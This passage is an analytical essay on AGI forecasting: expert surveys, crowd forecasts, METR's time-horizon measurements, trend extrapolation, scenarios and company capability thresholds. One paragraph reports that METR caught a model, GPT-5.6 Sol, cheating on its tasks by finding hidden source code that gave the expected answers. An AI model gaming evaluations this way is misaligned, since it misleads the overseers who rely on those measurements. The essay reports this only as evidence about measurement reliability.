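AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no individual had to notice the conflict. The answers may differ because people who read "every task" think of the kinds of tasks researchers test, such as translation or programming, while people who read "every occupation" think of priests, judges and nursery teachers. The question about occupations is only about whether machines could do the work, but people may answer whether anyone would want them to, without noticing the difference.

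Grace found another such effect in the 2016 survey. People gave later forecasts when asked how likely AI was to arrive by a given year than when asked for the year by which it would have a given chance of arriving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

Most respondents probably had no settled view of the date and based their answers on whatever the question brought to mind. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for forecasts at all, because it treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. This objection seems right about any single date, but changes in the answers to the same question are more informative, and both dates have moved earlier since 2022.

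### Individuals and crowds

People who run AI companies generally expect AGI sooner than the panel does. Hassabis expects it by 2028 or 2029. Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, has given 2028 as a reasonable middle estimate since about 2011. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999.

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. As of July 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast when a "weakly general" AI would arrive, and their combined date was August 2028. About 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI system would arrive, and their combined date was October 2032. The second question sets harder tests, such as having a robot assemble a model car.

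In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already clever enough in one sense, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. Its remaining problems are that it gets confused, makes things up and has a poor grasp of its situation, and he thinks these are improving quickly.

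Alexander's date would be earlier if AI sped up its own development, which he calls one of the biggest gaps in his understanding. It would be later if a shortage of computing power around 2028 slowed progress, or if notes turned out to be a poor substitute for learning on the job. He also expects a delay between AI becoming able to do the work and being used for it. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of AGI.

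Forecasts of superintelligence are rarer. The forecasting group Sentinel gives a range from 2028 to 2050, with a middle estimate of 2039, for AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. That forecast assumes no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | 2028 |
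| Metaculus | The first general AI system | 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Sentinel | Superintelligence, if nothing slows progress | 2039 |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI better than top professionals at all desk work, if the panel agrees before 2100 | 2050 |

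Different definitions explain some of the spread. If the last few occupations are much harder to automate than the rest, AGI by Alexander's definition could arrive years before AGI by the institute's. But definitions can't explain why Sentinel's forecasters expect superintelligence 11 years before the median expert expects AGI.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody has a record of forecasting AGI correctly, because it can arrive only once. We can check forecasts of smaller milestones, and in mathematics they were far too cautious. According to VentureBeat, respondents to the 2023 survey thought AI would take 27 years, until around 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Clay institute's million-dollar problems. In a 2025 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter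 gave it 30%.

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, three years after the AI Impacts survey. A strict judge might not count the proof, because Alpöge chose the direction. But even if AI needed several more years to solve such a problem alone, a forecast of 2050 would still look much too late.

The institute's panel also underestimated how fast AI was improving at programming. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, it forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Yet the median expert didn't expect eight-hour tasks until 2030, and the median superforecaster expected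 them in 2028.

The institute itself has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Superforecasters have also raised their estimates of the chance of AGI. In a tournament that ended in October 2022, they gave a median 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. Their 2026 answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2047. The definitions differ, but the increase is large for forecasters known for careful estimates.

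Other forecasts gave dates that were much too early. Turing's prediction about the imitation game was one of them, since the programs of 2000 were nowhere near fooling 30% of judges. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and have plenty of work for them.

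The recent forecasts that proved too late were mostly about tasks with a clear right answer, while Simon and Hinton predicted too early that AI would do whole jobs. Radiologists, for example, read scans, but they also decide which scans a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors. If this pattern holds, the experts' forecasts may be too late for mathematics and programming without being equally wrong about AGI as the institute defines it. A few famous cases can't establish the pattern, however, because people remember the most embarrassing forecasts.

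Superforecasters' skill may not carry over to AGI. They showed it mostly on political questions whose answers were known within months, so they could learn from their mistakes. Forecasters can't practice this way on questions about 2050, because the answers are decades away.

### Who answers and what they have to gain

For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 researchers, and 10% responded. If people who expect AGI soon are more likely to respond, the survey's forecasts will be too early. For example, if a quarter of researchers expect AGI before some date, but they are three times as likely to respond as the others, half of the responses will come from people who expect it by then. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar calculation for a question about human extinction in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). He found that a threefold difference in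 response rates could turn a true share of 20% into a reported 40%.

AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers responded to its survey at similar rates. This makes it less likely that the sample overrepresents some of those groups, but AI Impacts couldn't check whether the people who didn't reply held different opinions.

The sample may also be biased in the opposite direction. AI Impacts recruits people through their publications, and leading AI companies publish much less than they used to. Their staff are probably under-represented as a result, even though they see new models months before anyone else. Similarly, 77% of the people in O'Donovan and colleagues' sample are from universities and research organisations.

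Company staff know more about unreleased systems, but they also have more to gain from optimism. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune (2025) that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thinks this affects how they talk about AGI, including its dangers. But a professor who has spent a career on a rival method would like current methods to fail, and the 76% in the AAAI survey may include a few such people.

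O'Donovan and colleagues cite earlier research on other technologies, which found that the people closest to the work tend to be less certain about it than people one step away. An executive who deals mainly with investors may therefore sound more confident than the company's engineers, though this doesn't show which of them is right.

Forecasters may also copy each other. FutureSearch tracks people who make specific AGI forecasts and revise them, which excludes most of the famous people in AI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that only one of the people tracked, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier during 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

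This could be herding, but they had also all seen the same new models. Either way, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are likely to be wrong in the same direction. If $n$ forecasters make errors of similar size and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is $\rho$, their average is about as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With 20 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20 divided by 10.5, or about two.

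In December 2025, the Metaculus community forecast that weakly general AI would arrive in October 2027. By July 2026, the forecast had moved ten months later, to August 2028. This shift may be weak evidence about AI progress, because the question requires a single system to pass a specific set of tests, and the forecast date can slip simply because nobody has run them.

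## How assessors forecast capability without settling the question

Anyone who forecasts AGI has to define it. Assessors can avoid this by forecasting something narrower. Some extend a measured trend, and others describe several futures without choosing between them. Companies also decide in advance what they will do if their systems gain a particular capability. People who disagree about whether a machine could match the human mind can use all of these methods, but they tend to disagree again when they interpret the results.

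### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these professionals have about five years of relevant experience but don't know the particular project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, though someone who already knew the code might need much less.

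An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 320 minutes and $\beta$ is 1, the agent completes half of the 320-minute tasks, 80% of the 80-minute tasks and 20% of the 1,280-minute tasks.

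Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 320-minute horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for 320 minutes. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From five hours to a working month

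In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, so the number of doublings needed to get there is

$$\log_2 \frac{10{,}020}{320} \approx 5$$

How long five doublings take depends on which part of the past we extend. The seven-month doubling time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* covers the years from 2019, but growth has been faster in more recent years:

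| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month | Horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | About 2 working years |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | About 50 working years |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | Over 5,000 working years |

Errors in the starting figure matter less than the choice of trend. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. At the fastest rate, a horizon starting in that range would reach a working month between October 2026 and May 2027. In March, METR also corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Reducing the starting figure of 320 minutes by 20% would delay the date by about one month at the fastest rate and two at the slowest.

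ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by varying the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

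### What METR has measured since

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. The 89-day trend would have put it at about nine and a half hours, so progress seemed even faster than the fastest trend. But about 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when METR left these out in March, the figure fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, close to the slowest trend. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the difference mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

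The curve-fitting method can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on those easy tasks to fit, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of these. None took more than 30 hours, so METR could not have shown that a model had a horizon of a working month, even if one did.

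In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case, the model found hidden source code that gave the expected answer, which takes real skill, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored cheating attempts.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR had tried to keep up by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. For example, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered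 none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated from Anthropic's internal capability index that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If this is a 50% horizon, it fits the 131-day trend, which gives 37 hours for late November 2026, better than the 89-day trend, which gives 92 hours. But Todd's figure isn't a new measurement, because it assumes that the index and the time horizon still rise together.

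### An unseen ceiling

Every date in the table assumes that the trend will continue. It might level off, and we can't tell from the measurements so far whether it will.

Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, about what METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and later models improve on it in one of three ways. On the first path, the horizon keeps doubling. The other two paths start at almost the same rate but approach a ceiling of $L$ hours. After $n$ of the original doubling periods, the horizon on those paths is

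$$h(n) = \frac{L}{1 + (L-1)\,2^{-n}}$$

With ceilings of 1,000 and 100 hours, this gives:

| Doubling periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 4 hours | 4.0 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 15.8 hours | 13.9 hours |
| 6 | 64 hours | 60 hours | 39 hours |
| 8 | 256 hours | 204 hours | 72 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 506 hours | 91 hours |

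By the fourth period, the path without a ceiling has reached 16 hours, where METR's measurements become unreliable. The path with a 1,000-hour ceiling is 1.5% lower at that point, and the one with a 100-hour ceiling is 13% lower. METR says its confidence intervals often allow for a factor of two in both directions, so it couldn't reliably tell these paths apart. Yet models on the lowest path never reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks, while models on the other two eventually do.

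On a path like this, the horizon is not down to half of what the exponential trend predicts until it has reached about half the ceiling. An assessor whose measurements could be off by a factor of two might therefore not notice the ceiling until only one doubling was left below it. Measuring many models helps because the measurement errors partly cancel, but not if all the measurements share the same error.

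METR extends an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. It also points out that a curve with a ceiling can't be fitted reliably to early data, because tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. The lack of a slowdown is evidence against a ceiling just above present models but not against one 50 times higher.

How fast capability appears to grow also depends on the unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so some of the growth since then came from this easier range. The 89-day doubling time may therefore overstate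 future growth.

People who disagree about whether AI can reach human-level intelligence can accept every point on METR's chart and still disagree about where the curve goes next. Someone who agrees with Penrose that no computer can do everything a mind does may expect it to flatten below the human level, while someone who thinks the brain is an ordinary machine may see no reason for it to flatten there. The curve could also flatten because of a shortage of chips or the limits of language models, but neither would show whether machines in general can reach that level.

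### Time horizons and real work

Even without a ceiling, a time horizon measured on METR's tasks may be a poor guide to what agents do at work. In a January 2026 METR note, one of the original paper's main authors said that many people overstate the precision of time horizons and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the charts with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that on real research tasks, agents have an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Extrapolations from METR's tasks give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

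We can roughly check Naam's estimate of a 16-minute 80% horizon against the success rates OpenAI reported for October, which were 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on those of four to eight hours. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths and fit METR's curve to these two points, the 80% horizon is also 16 minutes, and the 50% horizon is a little over two hours. The 80% figure is an extrapolation to tasks much shorter than those in either group, but it suggests that Naam's estimate is about right.

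METR expected a gap because its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and because people who know a project may do them up to ten times faster than the people METR times. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would only delay when AI could automate research by about five doublings, which take about 15 months at the fastest rate and two years and eight months at the slowest. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted. Five months is a short period, but if he is right, time horizons are a much weaker guide to when AI could automate research than to when it could pass METR's tests.

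### Scenarios for 2030

Extending a trend to 2030 isn't very helpful when the answer could be two or 5,000 working years. Bengio and colleagues instead use scenarios, drawing on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly rich countries. They consider it plausible that progress will slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research.

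Assessors describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may commit a country to measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave it unprotected. A ministry can use scenarios to consider how each policy would turn out in each possible future. For example, a law that takes four years to pass might be fine if AI progress stalls, but far too late if it accelerates.

The range is so wide that almost nothing could prove it wrong. To turn it into a forecast, someone has to identify signs of which scenario is happening. The best attempt so far is METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff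 said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. It also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present pace look more impressive than it is.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is very worried about an intelligence explosion, agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

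A faster pace also won't necessarily keep increasing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the study a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. Davidson thinks the study refutes the view that a shortage of computing power would already have prevented AI labour from speeding up research. The shortage could still matter later, when much more AI labour is competing for the same chips.

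Scenarios let people disagree about whether AI can reach human-level or superhuman intelligence without having to say so. One adviser may expect AI progress to plateau because power stations take years to build, and another because they believe no computer can think. They would recommend the same policies for 2030 but quite different ones for 2050, because the power stations will eventually be built.

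### Capability thresholds

Companies have to decide on safeguards before they know which scenario is right. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Many of these frameworks rely on rules of the form "if a system can do X, then we will do Y", which don't require a date or a definition of AGI.

Anthropic has a threshold of this kind for AI research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company would reach it if its AI sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, it said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold.

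Whether they have since reached it is disputed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra as saying that, on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, "the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed." METR's central estimates fall just short of that threshold, which is two years of progress in one year. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the earlier rate. The same calculation gives 1.24 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.6 at the top.

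A rule that avoids defining AGI can still be hard to apply. Assessors have to agree on what counts as a normal year of progress and on how much of the speed-up AI caused. They also need the company's data, which they get only if the company agrees. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, but said it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any threshold. OpenAI thinks companies should have to measure and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, which would at least give outsiders something to check.

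Anthropic's threshold measures the speed of research, so an AI that is excellent at programming and poor at everything else could cross it. A threshold for fully automated AI research would come much closer to a definition of human-level ability, because the system would have to choose worthwhile questions, design experiments, notice wrong results and decide what to try next without a person stepping in. METR's November tests suggest that models still lack some of this judgment. Few people would call a system that had all of it narrow, even if it were bad at nursing or diplomacy.

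A company can write a rule about such a system without believing that one is possible, just as a city can have a rule for earthquakes without predicting one. If the threshold is unreachable, the safeguards never come into force and little is lost. This works less well when the safeguards take years to prepare, because the company then has to estimate when it will need them. Making a model hard for a government to steal, for example, may mean rebuilding data centres and changing how thousands of people work. A company that thinks fully automated research is impossible will not start that work, while one that expects it within two years may already be late.

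### Two limitations from February 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a table of AI's abilities and limitations, which lets us partly test how well descriptions of current systems serve as forecasts. They listed multi-day projects and mathematics that requires novel insight among the things AI could not do.

The limitation on mathematics lasted about nine months at most, until the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Someone could credit Alpöge with the crucial insight, but he says Claude also supplied some of the ideas.

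The limitation on multi-day projects is harder to judge. In May, three months after the table appeared, Mythos reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days, on self-contained tasks with a 50% success rate. On OpenAI's own research tasks, agents still failed about two-thirds of the time at work that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of agents in 11 valuable fields, including law, finance and chip design, and the best model scored only 12%. The test is very hard by design, so the score doesn't show how an average professional would compare, but it doesn't suggest that agents can do a week's work unsupervised.

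The table described AI in February and may well have been accurate then. It would mislead only readers who took it as a guide to what AI would be unable to do by the end of the year. Those readers could have used a trend line to anticipate progress on the longer tasks, but METR's chart doesn't cover mathematical discovery, and most of the researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected a result like the Riemann proof to take decades.
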